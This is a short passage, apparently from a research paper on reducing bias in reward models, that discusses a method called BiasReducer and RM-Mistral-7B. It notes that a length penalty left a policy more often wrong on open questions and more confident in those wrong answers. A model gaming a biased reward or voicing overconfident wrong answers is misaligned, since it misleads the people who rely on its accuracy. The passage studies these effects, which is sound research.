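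But RM-Mistral-7B had by far the largest gain on the Arena test, so it may have had more bias to remove than most reward models. A general quality rating could also miss damage like that from the length penalty, which left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged but made the policy give more wrong answers to open questions and sound surer of them. Testing the same policies on TriviaQA and measuring their stated confidence would show whether BiasReducer avoids this problem.
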